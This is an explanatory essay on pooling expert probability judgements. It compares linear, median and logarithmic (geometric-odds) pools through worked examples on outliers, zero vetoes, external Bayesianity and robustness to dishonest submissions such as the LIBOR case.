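# Pooling expert opinions with geometric means, outlier-resistant weights and error models, and using the result as a prior

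## What does it mean to pool expert opinions, and what can go wrong?

Opinion pooling means combining several people's opinions about an uncertain matter into one, using a formula called a pooling rule. Researchers have studied the mathematical properties of such rules since at least the 1960s. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) imagine three epidemiologists who study the spread of polio. One thinks it 20% probable that the disease will be gone by 2030, another 60%, and the third 70%. Someone briefing a policymaker may need a single figure. So may someone who wants to score the group's forecasts over the years, or an outsider who wants to revise their own opinion after hearing all three. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) also describes a use within statistics, where pooling can supply the starting belief for an analysis when several statisticians hold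 different ones.

When experts agree, the pooled opinion is the one they share. When they disagree even mildly, there is no obvious way to combine their opinions, and the choice of method depends partly on what the pooled figure is for. A committee may want a fair compromise that counts every member equally, while a forecaster wants the figure closest to the truth and is willing to give better-informed members more weight.

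### Probabilities, estimates and distributions

An expert may give a probability for an event (a 15% chance that a dam will need repair this year), an estimate of a quantity (the repair will cost £2 million), or a full distribution, which spreads probability over all the values the quantity might take. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists for both estimates and distributions. For inflation, they give a single figure and then a probability for each of a series of ranges. In May 2024, the average forecaster gave a 40% probability that core inflation for that year would be between 2.5% and 2.9%, according to *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a Liberty Street Economics post by Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed.

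A distribution carries the most information, because anyone who has it can work out an estimate (its mean) and the probability of any event involving the quantity. An estimate of 2.5% alone doesn't show how unsure the expert is. Suppose one economist is certain that inflation will fall between 1% and 2%, and another is certain that it will fall between 3% and 4%. Averaging their central estimates, 1.5% and 3.5%, gives 2.5%, which both of them rule out. Averaging their distributions also gives a mean of 2.5%, but the pooled distribution has two humps with nothing between them, so it still shows the disagreement. Elkin and Pettigrew pool distributions when the opinions are about a quantity. To combine two people's views of the distance from Bristol to Rotterdam, they would pool the probabilities for each possible distance and then compute an expected distance.

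### Odds, log-odds and Bayes' theorem

Much of the theory is easier in odds than in probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, which a bookmaker would quote as 4 to 1 against. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They rise from minus infinity to plus infinity as the probability rises from 0% to 100%, and are zero at 50%.

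Odds also give the shortest form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of data. Suppose an engineer thinks it 20% probable that a seal inside a pump has cracked. This belief, before any test, is the prior. The pump then fails a pressure test. Pumps with cracked seals fail that test 60% of the time, and pumps with sound seals fail it 10% of the time. Those two figures, the probability of the data under each hypothesis, are the likelihood, and their ratio is 6. The theorem is:

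posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 6 gives odds of 1.5, so the posterior, the engineer's belief after the test, is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. In log-odds the multiplication becomes an addition, −1.4 + 1.8 = 0.4. Evidence therefore moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount, wherever they started, provided they agree on the likelihood. A colleague who started at 0.01% would reach only 0.06% after the same failed test. A prior of exactly 0% or 100% never moves, because multiplying odds of zero or infinity by a positive finite ratio leaves them unchanged.

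### The linear pool, the median and a panel of five

The oldest and most familiar pooling rule is the linear pool, the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities or distributions. Each expert i gets a weight wᵢ, none of them negative, and the weights add up to one. The pooled probability of an event is then

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Dietrich and List illustrate linear pooling with three climate experts who assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to the same amount of warming. Equal weights give 0.5. If the first expert is by far the most competent and gets a weight of 0.8, with 0.1 for each of the others, the result is 0.36. If one expert gets all the weight, the result is that expert's probability. The Philadelphia survey's published chart of average probabilities is an equal-weight linear pool of its forecasters' distributions.

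The median is the middle opinion when opinions are sorted by size, or the midpoint of the middle two when their number is even. An early champion was the statistician Francis Galton. In his 1907 paper "One Vote, One Value", he asked how a jury should settle on damages, or a committee on a grant, when every member has a different sum in mind and all should have equal authority (*Life and Letters of Francis Galton*). He chose the middle sum because a majority of voters would think any other sum too high or too low. He complained that the average gives "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (*Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of the same biography).

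An invented panel will serve as a running example. Five experts give probabilities for the same event:

| Expert | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.136 | −1.99 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.176 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.250 | −1.39 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | −9.21 |

The arithmetic mean, which is the linear pool with equal weights, is 11.4%, and the median is 12%. Without the fifth expert, the arithmetic mean would be 14.25%. How much of an outlier the fifth opinion is depends on the scale. In percentage points, 0.01% is about as far below 10% as 20% is above it, but in log-odds the gap below is 7.0 and the gap above is 0.8.

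The case for using the linear pool as the default rule rests on more than familiarity. Dietrich and List describe a theorem, proved around 1980 by Aczél and Wagner and separately by McConway, that applies when there are more than two possible states of the world. It shows that linear pools are the only rules under which the pooled probability of any event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event and a unanimous panel always gets its own opinion back. The median can fail to produce a probability distribution. If three experts assign probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) to three exclusive outcomes, the median for each outcome is 0.3, and the three medians add up to only 0.9. This problem does not arise for a single yes-or-no event with an odd number of experts.

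Under the theorem, however, an expert's weight has to be the same for every event, so a linear pool cannot give an oceanographer more weight on sea ice and less on emissions within one analysis. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as fair but not as a way to find the truth, because it may use the experts' information badly. For finding the truth, they favour rules that multiply opinions, including the logarithmic pool, which is a rescaled geometric mean.

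### Four faults

The fifth expert's 0.01%, far from the other four estimates, may be a slip of the decimal point, a misreading of the question, or crankiness of the kind that Galton had in mind. It may also be the best-informed opinion on the panel. Suppose all five experts began at 15%, and only the fifth then saw a new piece of evidence. By Bayes' theorem, moving from 15% to 0.01% takes evidence about 1,760 times more probable if the event is not coming than if it is. Evidence that strong is unusual, but a signed contract or a failed part can supply it, and four colleagues who have not seen it will go on giving 10% to 20% in good faith. We cannot tell from the five numbers alone whether the outlier is a mistake or reflects private evidence. To judge that, we need something else, such as the expert's reasons, a track record, or an assumption about how often experts blunder.

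Galton's data give some reason for caution about discounting extreme guesses. In a contest to guess the dressed weight of an ox, the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of less than 1%, according to the table in *Statistical Investigations*. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, corrected some errors in the figures and found that the mean guess matched the true weight exactly. The extreme guesses did not make the mean less accurate in this contest, though one contest can't show whether the mean or the median is better in general.

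Bias is an error that tends in one direction. If only one expert has it, such as a surveyor who always underestimates repair costs, the other experts' opinions dilute it, and a record of past estimates may expose it. A bias that the whole panel shares is harder to deal with. If a quantity is really 100 and five experts who rely on the same faulty report put it at 108, 110, 111, 113 and 118, the mean is 112 and the median is 111. Any pooling rule that stays within the range of the opinions will give at least 108. The experts' close agreement makes the problem worse because it looks like confirmation.

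Overconfidence affects the width of an opinion more than its position. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, note that when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the truth, the ranges contain it as little as 50% of the time. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports a study of 16,559 economic forecasts from the Philadelphia survey, going back to 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they claimed to be 100% sure, they were right about two times in three. If these 100% forecasts were used as priors in Bayes' theorem, about a third would be wrong, and no data could correct them.

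Del Negro's analysis of the same survey, for 1982 to 2022, compares the squared errors of the forecasts with the variance of the forecasters' own distributions. The ratio should average one if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly. One to two years ahead, it ran from two to four, which means typical errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as the distributions implied. Less than a year ahead, it fell below one, so the forecasters were more accurate than they thought. The long-range estimates are imprecise, and for inflation the margins of error always include a ratio of one. Still, widening every expert's distribution at all horizons would probably make the short-range forecasts worse while improving the long-range ones.

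The remaining fault is deliberate misreporting. Unlike someone who makes an honest error, a misreporter can choose the false figure with the pooling rule in mind. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) opens with five judges scoring an athlete, some of whom may have been bribed to push the score up or down. Its model assumes the worst case, in which the dishonest experts know the truth, see the honest experts' reports and can conspire.

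Something close to that happened with LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that fed into contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars and was an average of figures submitted by a panel of banks. In 2012 Britain's financial regulator, the FSA, fined Barclays £59.5 million. The FSA's *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings* describes how the bank's submissions took account of requests from its own derivatives traders, who stood to profit from the result, and how the bank lowered its figures during the financial crisis because senior managers worried about the press. The calculation already used trimming. Until February 2011 the dollar panel had sixteen banks, and the published rate left out the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight. Trimming limits the effect of one false figure but doesn't remove it, because a bank that moves from the bottom of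 the list to the top changes which eight figures remain. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two traders in rate-rigging cases, one of them formerly at Barclays, after deciding that their trials had been unfair, as PBS's *UK Supreme Court quashes 2 bank traders' convictions* (2025) relates. Those criminal cases were separate from the regulator's action against the bank.

### Influence and breakdown point

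One measure of how well a pooling rule stands up to a bad opinion is influence, which is how far the pooled result moves when one opinion changes. In a linear pool, if an expert with weight w moves by some amount, the pool moves by w times that amount. On the five-expert panel, with weights of one fifth, the fifth expert could raise the pool from 11.4% to 31.4% by switching from 0.01% to 100%. The median would rise from 12% to at most 15%, however high the fifth expert went.

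The breakdown point is the share of the opinions that somebody must corrupt before the pooled result can move arbitrarily far. When experts estimate a quantity, one extreme enough estimate can drag the arithmetic mean anywhere, so the mean of five estimates breaks down at one in five, and the share shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. The median of five breaks down only when three of the estimates are bad, and for large panels its breakdown point approaches 50%. No sensible rule can do better, because once the bad opinions outnumber the good, nobody can tell from the numbers alone which group is which.

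Probabilities need more care because they cannot go below 0 or above 100%. An expert with a weight of one fifth can never move a linear pool by more than 20 percentage points. The fifth expert is already so close to 0 that going from 0.01% to 0.0001% lowers the panel's mean by only about 0.002 points. On the log-odds scale, the same step goes from −9.2 to −13.8, and a further step to 0.000001% goes to −18.4. Log-odds are unbounded, so a single expert can move an average of log-odds by any amount.

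## How does the geometric mean pool opinions, and why is it favoured?

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. If three builders put the cost of a repair at £1 million, £2 million and £13.5 million, the three numbers multiply to 27 and the geometric mean is £3 million. The arithmetic mean is £5.5 million. Experts can have unequal weights, which add up to one as in the linear pool, and the pooled estimate is then

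x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

A forecaster can compute the geometric mean by averaging the logarithms of the estimates and converting back, because logarithms turn products into sums. Errors then count as ratios, so an estimate of twice the true cost and one of half the true cost cancel exactly. That suits costs, casualty counts and waiting times, where people tend to be wrong by a multiple rather than a fixed amount. The geometric mean is not meaningful for quantities that can be negative, and a single estimate of zero makes the pooled estimate zero.

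### Why probabilities need rescaling

The probability that an event happens and the probability that it does not must add up to one, but the geometric means of several experts' probabilities generally do not. The three epidemiologists' probabilities that polio will be gone, 20%, 60% and 70%, have a geometric mean of 43.8%. The geometric mean of the complements, 80%, 40% and 30%, is 45.8%. These add up to 89.6%, so Elkin and Pettigrew divide each by that total, which gives 48.9% and 51.1%.

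This rescaling is the same thing as pooling odds. Write G for the geometric mean of the probabilities and H for the geometric mean of their complements. The rescaled probability is G/(G + H), so its odds are G/H. A ratio of two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the ratios, which here are the experts' odds, p/(1 − p). Hence

pooled log-odds = w₁ × log-odds₁ + … + wₙ × log-odds ₙ

The epidemiologists' odds are 0.25, 1.5 and 2.33. Their geometric mean is 0.957, or 48.9% again. Because evidence adds to log-odds, *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* interprets the result as an average of the experts' Bayesian evidence. Pooling odds also gives consistent answers whether the question is if an event will happen or if it won't, since the odds against an event are the reciprocal of the odds for it. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities without rescaling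 would give eradication 43.8% if the panel were asked whether polio will be gone, and 54.2% if asked whether it will persist.

Here are four estimates of the probability of a nuclear war in a given year:

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.40% | 1 to 70 | −4.25 |
| 2.21% | 1 to 44 | −3.79 |
| 0.39% | 1 to 255 | −5.54 |
| 0.40% | 1 to 249 | −5.52 |

The arithmetic mean is 1.10%, and the two higher estimates account for 82% of it. The mean log-odds is −4.78, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 119, or a probability of 0.84%. Rescaling hardly matters for events this rare, and the plain geometric mean of the four probabilities is 0.83%. The odds at 1.10% are 1.3 times the odds at 0.84%, and if the pooled figure later serves as a prior, the posterior odds will differ by the same factor under Bayes' theorem. On the panel of five experts, the linear pool gave 11.4%, but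 the geometric mean of the odds gives only 3.5%, because the fifth expert's 0.01% is so far from the others in log-odds.

### Pooling whole distributions

When the experts have distributions f₁(θ), …, fₙ(θ) over the possible values θ of some quantity, the logarithmic pool is

f(θ) = f₁(θ)^w₁ × … × fₙ(θ)^wₙ / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all values of θ, or its integral if θ is continuous. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, use Hölder's inequality to prove that a suitable rescaling constant exists for any finite number of proper distributions. The experts' distributions must overlap, however. The two economists who were certain of different inflation ranges leave no value to which both give any probability, so Z is zero and there is no pool.

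If the same two economists had drawn narrow bell curves around 1.5% and 3.5%, the logarithmic pool would have one peak between them, whereas the linear pool would have two. Carvalho and colleagues prove more generally that if every expert's density is log-concave (its logarithm never curves upwards, which rules out a second peak), the logarithmic pool is log-concave too, and that no other pooling rule guarantees this. Some sampling algorithms depend on log-concavity. However, the single peak may be where neither expert thought the answer was, and a reader who sees only the pool will not know that they disagreed.

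### Updating before or after pooling

The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is its external Bayesianity, which means that the group gets the same result whether the experts update on shared evidence and then pool, or pool and then update. Albert Madansky introduced the idea in 1964, in RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups*. He wanted the group's decisions to look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

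In the earlier pump example, a failed pressure test multiplies the odds of a cracked seal by 6. Before the test, one engineer puts the probability of a cracked seal at 20% and a colleague at 50%.

| Rule, with equal weights | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 76.4% | 72.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 75% | 75% |
| Product of odds (each weight is one) | 60% | 90% |

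The proof takes a few lines. Let L(θ) be the probability of the data if the true value is θ, and suppose all the experts accept it. By Bayes' theorem, expert i's posterior is L(θ)fᵢ(θ)/cᵢ, where cᵢ is the overall probability that this expert's prior gave to the data. Multiplying the posteriors together, each raised to its weight, gives

L(θ)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × f₁(θ)^w₁ × … × fₙ(θ)^wₙ / (c₁^w₁ × … × cₙ^wₙ)

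The denominator does not depend on θ, so it disappears when we rescale, leaving the pooled prior multiplied by the likelihood raised to the power of the sum of the weights. Bayes' theorem uses the likelihood itself, so the weights must sum to one. In the last row of the table they sum to two, so one failed test counts twice and the pooled odds rise from 0.25 to 9, a factor of 36.

Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, points out an exception for evidence that rules out some outcomes without distinguishing among the rest. L(θ) is then either 0 or 1, and raising it to a positive power changes nothing, so the weights can have any sum as long as at least one is positive. Other evidence is itself uncertain, such as a gauge read in bad light, which makes a high pressure more probable without establishing it. Bayesians often handle such evidence with Jeffrey conditioning, a generalisation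 of ordinary updating. Wagner (2010) proves that, for discrete distributions, an externally Bayesian rule also gives the same answer under Jeffrey conditioning whether updating comes before or after pooling, provided that the experts agree on how far the observation shifts the odds. Requiring them to agree on the final probabilities would be wrong, since experts with different initial probabilities should reach different final ones.

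### Is it the only such rule?

Several theorems single out the logarithmic pool, each under its own conditions. Genest's 1983 thesis, *Towards a consensus of opinion*, considers rules that compute a number at each θ from the experts' densities at that θ alone, using the same function for every θ, and then rescale. Among these, the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule, given a "richness" condition on the space of events. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, published a version with non-negative weights that sum to one, under regularity conditions. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described all externally Bayesian rules and the conditions under which they must take the geometric form.

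Dietrich's version applies to a finite set of more than two outcomes, with at least one outcome that every expert considers possible. It requires the pool to change continuously with the opinions and to be uniform when every expert's distribution is uniform. Dietrich notes that these requirements are too weak if all probabilities must be positive, because the weights can then vary with the opinions in certain systematic ways. Carvalho and colleagues overstate the result when they call the logarithmic pool the only externally Bayesian rule without mentioning such conditions.

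For a yes-or-no event, shared evidence adds the same amount to every expert's log-odds, so the middle expert stays in the middle. With an odd number of experts, taking the median probability therefore gives the same result before or after updating, and so does averaging the log-odds without the highest and the lowest. So a pool for a single event can be both externally Bayesian and resistant to outliers. With three or more outcomes, the median is no longer externally Bayesian, because each expert's posterior has its own rescaling constant.

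A second characterisation uses a property called relative propensity consistency. A pooling method has this property if, for any two possible values a and b, whenever every expert's ratio of the probability of a to the probability of b is at least as high on one occasion as on another, the pooled ratio is too. Carvalho and colleagues report a 1984 theorem by Genest and others that only the logarithmic pool has this property when there are at least three possible values.

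The linear pool fails because an expert who gives two outcomes little probability has little influence on their pooled ratio. Suppose one expert assigns (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) to three outcomes and another assigns (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). The linear pool makes the first two outcomes equally probable. If the first expert moves to (0.08, 0.02, 0.90), that expert still considers the first outcome four times as probable as the second, but the linear pool now makes the second more than twice as probable as the first. The logarithmic pool makes them equally probable in both cases.

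### What the rule gives up

The linear pool guarantees that each event can be pooled on its own. The corresponding property for distributions is called marginalisation. A joint distribution over rainfall and temperature contains a distribution for rainfall alone, its marginal. Under a rule with marginalisation, pooling the experts' rainfall distributions gives the same answer as pooling their joint distributions and then taking the rainfall marginal. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, report that only linear pools have this property, including versions that mix in a fixed prior distribution.

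Elkin and Pettigrew's two weather forecasters show how the logarithmic pool loses it:

| | Heavy rain | Light rain | No rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rodrigo | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Stefan | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Logarithmic pool | 24.3% | 24.3% | 51.5% |

Both forecasters think rain and no rain equally probable. If we merge the two kinds of rain before pooling, the pool agrees with them. If we pool all three outcomes, the probability of no rain rises to 51.5%, because the geometric mean of two different numbers is smaller than their arithmetic mean, and the forecasters differ only about the kind of rain. Disagreement within a category therefore lowers its pooled probability. If both forecasters had put rain at 50.5%, divided in the same proportions, the pool would put it at 49%, reversing their shared judgement that rain was more likely than not. Relative propensity consistency applies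 to comparisons between single outcomes but not between groups of outcomes. Pooling the odds of each outcome separately does not help either, since in this case it gives 24.0%, 24.0% and 50%, which do not add up to one. Allard and colleagues stress that rules which agree for yes-or-no events can differ when there are more outcomes.

The essay *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* attributes a similar three-outcome puzzle to the merging of outcomes rather than the pooling, because Bayesian updating is not well defined once outcomes have been merged. Suppose a radar echo appears 90% of the time before heavy rain, 30% before light rain and 10% before a dry day. Rodrigo and Stefan agree on these figures, but the probability of the echo given rain of either kind is 50% for Rodrigo and 70% for Stefan, because Stefan expects more of the rain to be heavy. After merging, they no longer share a likelihood,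 so external Bayesianity does not apply. The practical lesson is to pool over the finest set of outcomes that later evidence will distinguish, and to fix that set before looking at the answers.

The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley went further and argued that marginalisation is a flawed requirement. A supra-Bayesian decision maker treats the experts' statements as data. What Rodrigo and Stefan think about heavy rain may reveal something about how they reached their 50%, so the decision maker has no reason to expect the same answer after discarding that information.

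The same reasoning counts against external Bayesianity. Evidence about the world is also evidence about the experts, which fixed weights ignore. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks it very probable that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very improbable. When the newspaper shows that Sugar did win, it seems natural to give Daniel more weight in the pooled opinion about today's race. A theorem by Raiffa shows that, for the linear pool to stay consistent with Bayes' theorem, each expert's new weight must be proportional to the old weight times the probability that the expert gave to the evidence. In the pump example, the first engineer gave a failed test a probability of 20% and the second gave it 35%. Their weights become 0.36 and 0.64, and the linear pool of their posteriors is 76.4%, the same as when they pool before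 updating.

Dietrich calls the failure to update properly a "death penalty for the averaging rule", at least for those who accept the Bayesian paradigm. Raiffa's theorem weakens this objection considerably, because a linear pool is fully Bayesian if its weights change with the evidence. This method requires a record of how probable each expert thought each piece of evidence was, and an expert who gives the data an unusually high probability by luck gains as much weight as one who does so by skill.

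The linear pool also has an advantage. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, find that it preserves a consensus about whether the data are evidence for or against a value of θ, and that other rules do not. Data raise an expert's probability for θ when L(θ) is greater than cᵢ, the expert's overall probability for the data. A linear pool of the priors gives the data a probability equal to the weighted average of the cᵢ. If L(θ) exceeds every cᵢ, it exceeds their average, so the pooled probability of θ also rises. A logarithmic pool can give the data a higher probability than any expert did, so the group's probability for θ may fall even though every member's rose. *Combining Statistical Evidence When Evidence Is Measured by Relative Belief* (2025) also finds the linear pool's properties the most appropriate for combining evidence in this sense.

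### Two averages of divergence

The two pools also solve two versions of one problem. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of g from f,

D(f‖g) = Σ f(θ) ln[f(θ)/g(θ)]

is the average penalty, calculated with f's probabilities, for using g in place of f. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it usually changes if f and g swap places. Suppose we want the distribution g that is closest on average to the experts'. We can minimise the weighted average of D(fᵢ‖g) or the weighted average of D(g‖fᵢ).

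In the first version, g enters only through −Σ m(θ) ln g(θ), where m is the linear pool. That expression is smallest when g equals m, so the linear pool is the answer. In the second version, the weighted average works out to

D(g‖f) − ln Z

where f is the logarithmic pool and Z its rescaling sum. The first term is zero when g equals f, so the logarithmic pool is the answer. The amount left over, −ln Z, measures how much the experts disagree. For the epidemiologists, Z is 0.896 and −ln Z is 0.11.

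*A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* makes this comparison, which explains why the pools differ so much on the panel of five. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the fifth expert's 0.01% and the linear pool's 11.4% is only 0.12 when calculated with the expert's probabilities, but 0.70 when calculated with the linear pool's, because the event would then sometimes happen after the expert had almost ruled it out. The logarithmic pool minimises divergence calculated with the pool's own probabilities, so it moves a long way towards the fifth expert. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either direction. Genest's thesis likewise finds that the rule with the greatest expected information depends on how one defines information, and that Kullback and Leibler's definition gives the linear pool.

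### When each expert knows something different

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that every expert has seen, but experts often disagree because they have seen different things. In an example that Elkin and Pettigrew take from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident about a dose and then learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. This should make the doctor more confident, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 96.5%, because any weighted average of log-odds for a single event lies between the two opinions.

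If only one expert sees a piece of evidence, the logarithmic pool raises the evidence's likelihood ratio to the power of that expert's weight. In the earlier case, all five experts begin at 15% and only the fifth sees new evidence, which divides that expert's odds by 1,760. Because the fifth expert has a weight of one fifth, the pool divides the odds by only about 4.5 and arrives at 3.8%. If all five had seen the evidence, each would say 0.01%.

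Each weight must be one for private evidence to count fully. Dietrich proves that the resulting rule, which multiplies the experts' probabilities and rescales, is the only one that updates correctly on private evidence in the form of a likelihood and leaves a unanimous uniform opinion unchanged. But it counts shared evidence once per expert, as the last row of the pump table showed. Dietrich also proves that no rule handles both private and shared evidence correctly.

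A panel that knows its shared prior can avoid part of this difficulty by multiplying the experts' odds and dividing by the prior odds once for every expert but one. If the prior is 15%, four experts stay there and the fifth says 0.01%, the result is 0.01%. The method assumes that the experts' evidence is independent once we know whether the event will happen, and Allard and colleagues derive a formula of this type from such an assumption. The assumption fails when experts have read the same reports.

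Even so, the ordinary logarithmic pool matches a full supra-Bayesian update in at least one setting. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, assume a finite number of possible states and a common prior that gives each of them some probability. Each expert then privately learns, always correctly, that the true state lies in a certain set. Everyone knows in advance which sets each expert might learn, and all the experts report their complete posterior distributions. A pooling rule then gives the same result as updating the common prior on everybody's information together if and only if it is a logarithmic pool with non-zero weights that sum to one. The linear pool matches that update only when all the experts have learned the same thing.

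One of their examples has four equally probable states. The first expert learns that the true state is 1, 2 or 3, and the second learns that it is 1 or 4, so it must be state 1. The logarithmic pool gives state 1 a probability of 100%, because the second expert assigns zero to states 2 and 3 and the first assigns zero to state 4. The linear pool gives state 1 only 5/12 and spreads the rest over states that one of the experts knows to be false. Critics usually count an expert's ability to veto a state by assigning it zero as the logarithmic pool's worst defect, but in this example it lets the pool identify the true state.

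In the proof, every posterior is the common prior restricted to a smaller set of states and rescaled. On the states that all the experts still allow, their probabilities are therefore proportional to the prior, and so is their weighted geometric mean, provided the weights sum to one. The sizes of the individual weights make no difference, and Baccelli and Stewart note that some may even be negative. This is a sign that the theorem has little to do with ordinary panels. It assumes that experts learn only by ruling states out, so it gives no guidance on how to weigh a 10% against a 20% when both come from evidence that only makes an event more or less probable.

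Baccelli and Stewart acknowledge that reporting complete distributions is a very strong requirement. In the same example, if the two experts report only the probability that the state is 1 or 3, the first says 2/3 and the second says 1/2. The geometric mean of their odds gives 58.6%, although their combined information makes the event certain.

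## When does the geometric mean resist an extreme opinion, and when does it magnify one?

People often recommend the geometric mean as a way to stop one wild estimate from dominating an average. That works when the wild estimate is too high. When it is too low, the geometric mean can do worse than the arithmetic mean. Suppose four surveyors estimate the cost of a repair in thousands of pounds, and three of them say 10, 12 and 15:

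| Fourth estimate | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.2 | 12.3 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 36.6 | 259 | 13.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 9.3 | 11 |

An outlier's effect on the geometric mean depends on its ratio to the other estimates. An estimate of 1,000 is 82 times the geometric mean of the other three, so with four equal weights it raises the pooled figure by a factor of 3, the fourth root of 82. An estimate of 0.01 is about 1,200 times smaller than the geometric mean of the other three, so it lowers the pooled figure by a factor of 5.9. The arithmetic mean depends on differences instead. Because a cost cannot be negative, a low outlier can pull the arithmetic mean no lower than 9.25, but it can pull the geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero.

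High and low errors have equal effects if we measure them as ratios. The mirror image of 1,000 on this panel is 0.15, which would lower the geometric mean to 4.0, again a factor of 3. But the geometric mean's breakdown point is no better than the arithmetic mean's. If all four estimates are positive, one bad estimate can push either mean towards infinity, but only the geometric mean towards zero.

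### One expert's influence on a probability

For probabilities, the same thing happens in log-odds. On the panel of five, the first four experts give 10%, 12%, 15% and 20%, and the geometric mean of their odds is 13.9%. The result then depends on what the fifth expert says:

| Fifth expert | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.99% | 59% | 31% | 15% |
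| 1% | 8.5% | 11.6% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 3.5% | 11.4% | 12% |
| 0.0001% | 1.4% | 11.4% | 12% |
| 0.000001% | 0.6% | 11.4% | 12% |
| 0% | 0% | 11.4% | 12% |

If an expert with weight w changes their log-odds by some amount, the pooled log-odds change by w times that amount. Each time the fifth expert's odds fall by a factor of 100, the pooled odds fall by a factor of about 2.5 (the fifth root of 100), however extreme the expert's opinion already is. A dishonest fifth expert could therefore get almost any pooled probability they wanted. Reporting 99.93% would make it 50%, and reporting one in 6.4 million would make it 1%.

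The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* lists sensitivity to a single extreme opinion among its main objections to the geometric mean of odds, but a large panel gives more protection than the objection suggests. If 99 experts say 13.9% and one says 0.01%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 13.0%. To pull the pooled odds down to half the odds the other 99 give, that one expert would have to give a probability of about one in 10³¹. On a panel that size, the practical danger is an expert who says exactly zero, because that makes the pooled probability zero.

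### A single zero

In a logarithmic pool, any expert with positive weight can veto an event by giving it 0%, even if all the others think it probable. Linear pools have only a milder property called zero preservation, meaning that the pool gives an event 0% if every expert does. Dietrich and List rule out vetoes by defining geometric pooling only for experts who give every possible state of the world a positive probability.

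Whether the veto is a fault depends on where the zero came from. In the four-state example from Baccelli and Stewart, the zeros came from real evidence and the veto identified the true state. A zero that comes from rounding or overconfidence has the same effect on the pool. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, doubt that examples like the four-state one do much to support the geometric mean in particular. A pool built from harmonic means gives the same answer, and so does a rule that uses only which of a colleague's probabilities are zero. Anyone who reports a probability for every state has in effect revealed what they learned, so it would be easier to ask them for that directly.

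### Narrow distributions

Experts who give distributions can dominate a logarithmic pool without ruling anything out. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, point out that combining normal distributions (bell curves) comes down to combining their means and variances. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, and a weighted sum of quadratics is another quadratic, so the logarithmic pool is also a bell curve. For two experts with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, its mean μ and standard deviation σ satisfy

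1/σ² = w₁/σ₁² + w₂/σ₂²

μ = σ² × (w₁μ₁/σ₁² + w₂μ₂/σ₂²)

Each expert's influence on the pooled mean is proportional to their weight divided by their variance. Suppose one expert's distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another's has mean 10 and standard deviation 0.1. With equal weights, the second expert has 100 times the influence of the first. The pooled distribution has a mean of 9.9 and a standard deviation of 0.14, even though 9.9 is almost ten standard deviations from the first expert's mean.

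The formula for the width does not contain the means, so disagreement between them adds no width. The pooled standard deviation would be 0.14 whether the second expert's mean were 0 or 10,000. The linear pool of the same two opinions has a mean of 5, a standard deviation of about 5 and two separate humps. In the logarithmic calculation, the only sign of the disagreement is the rescaling constant Z, which the forecaster normally discards. Here −ln Z, the measure of disagreement from the previous section, is 25.6, but it would be 0.8 if the two means were the same. Reporting −ln Z next to the pool would at least warn readers that the experts disagree.

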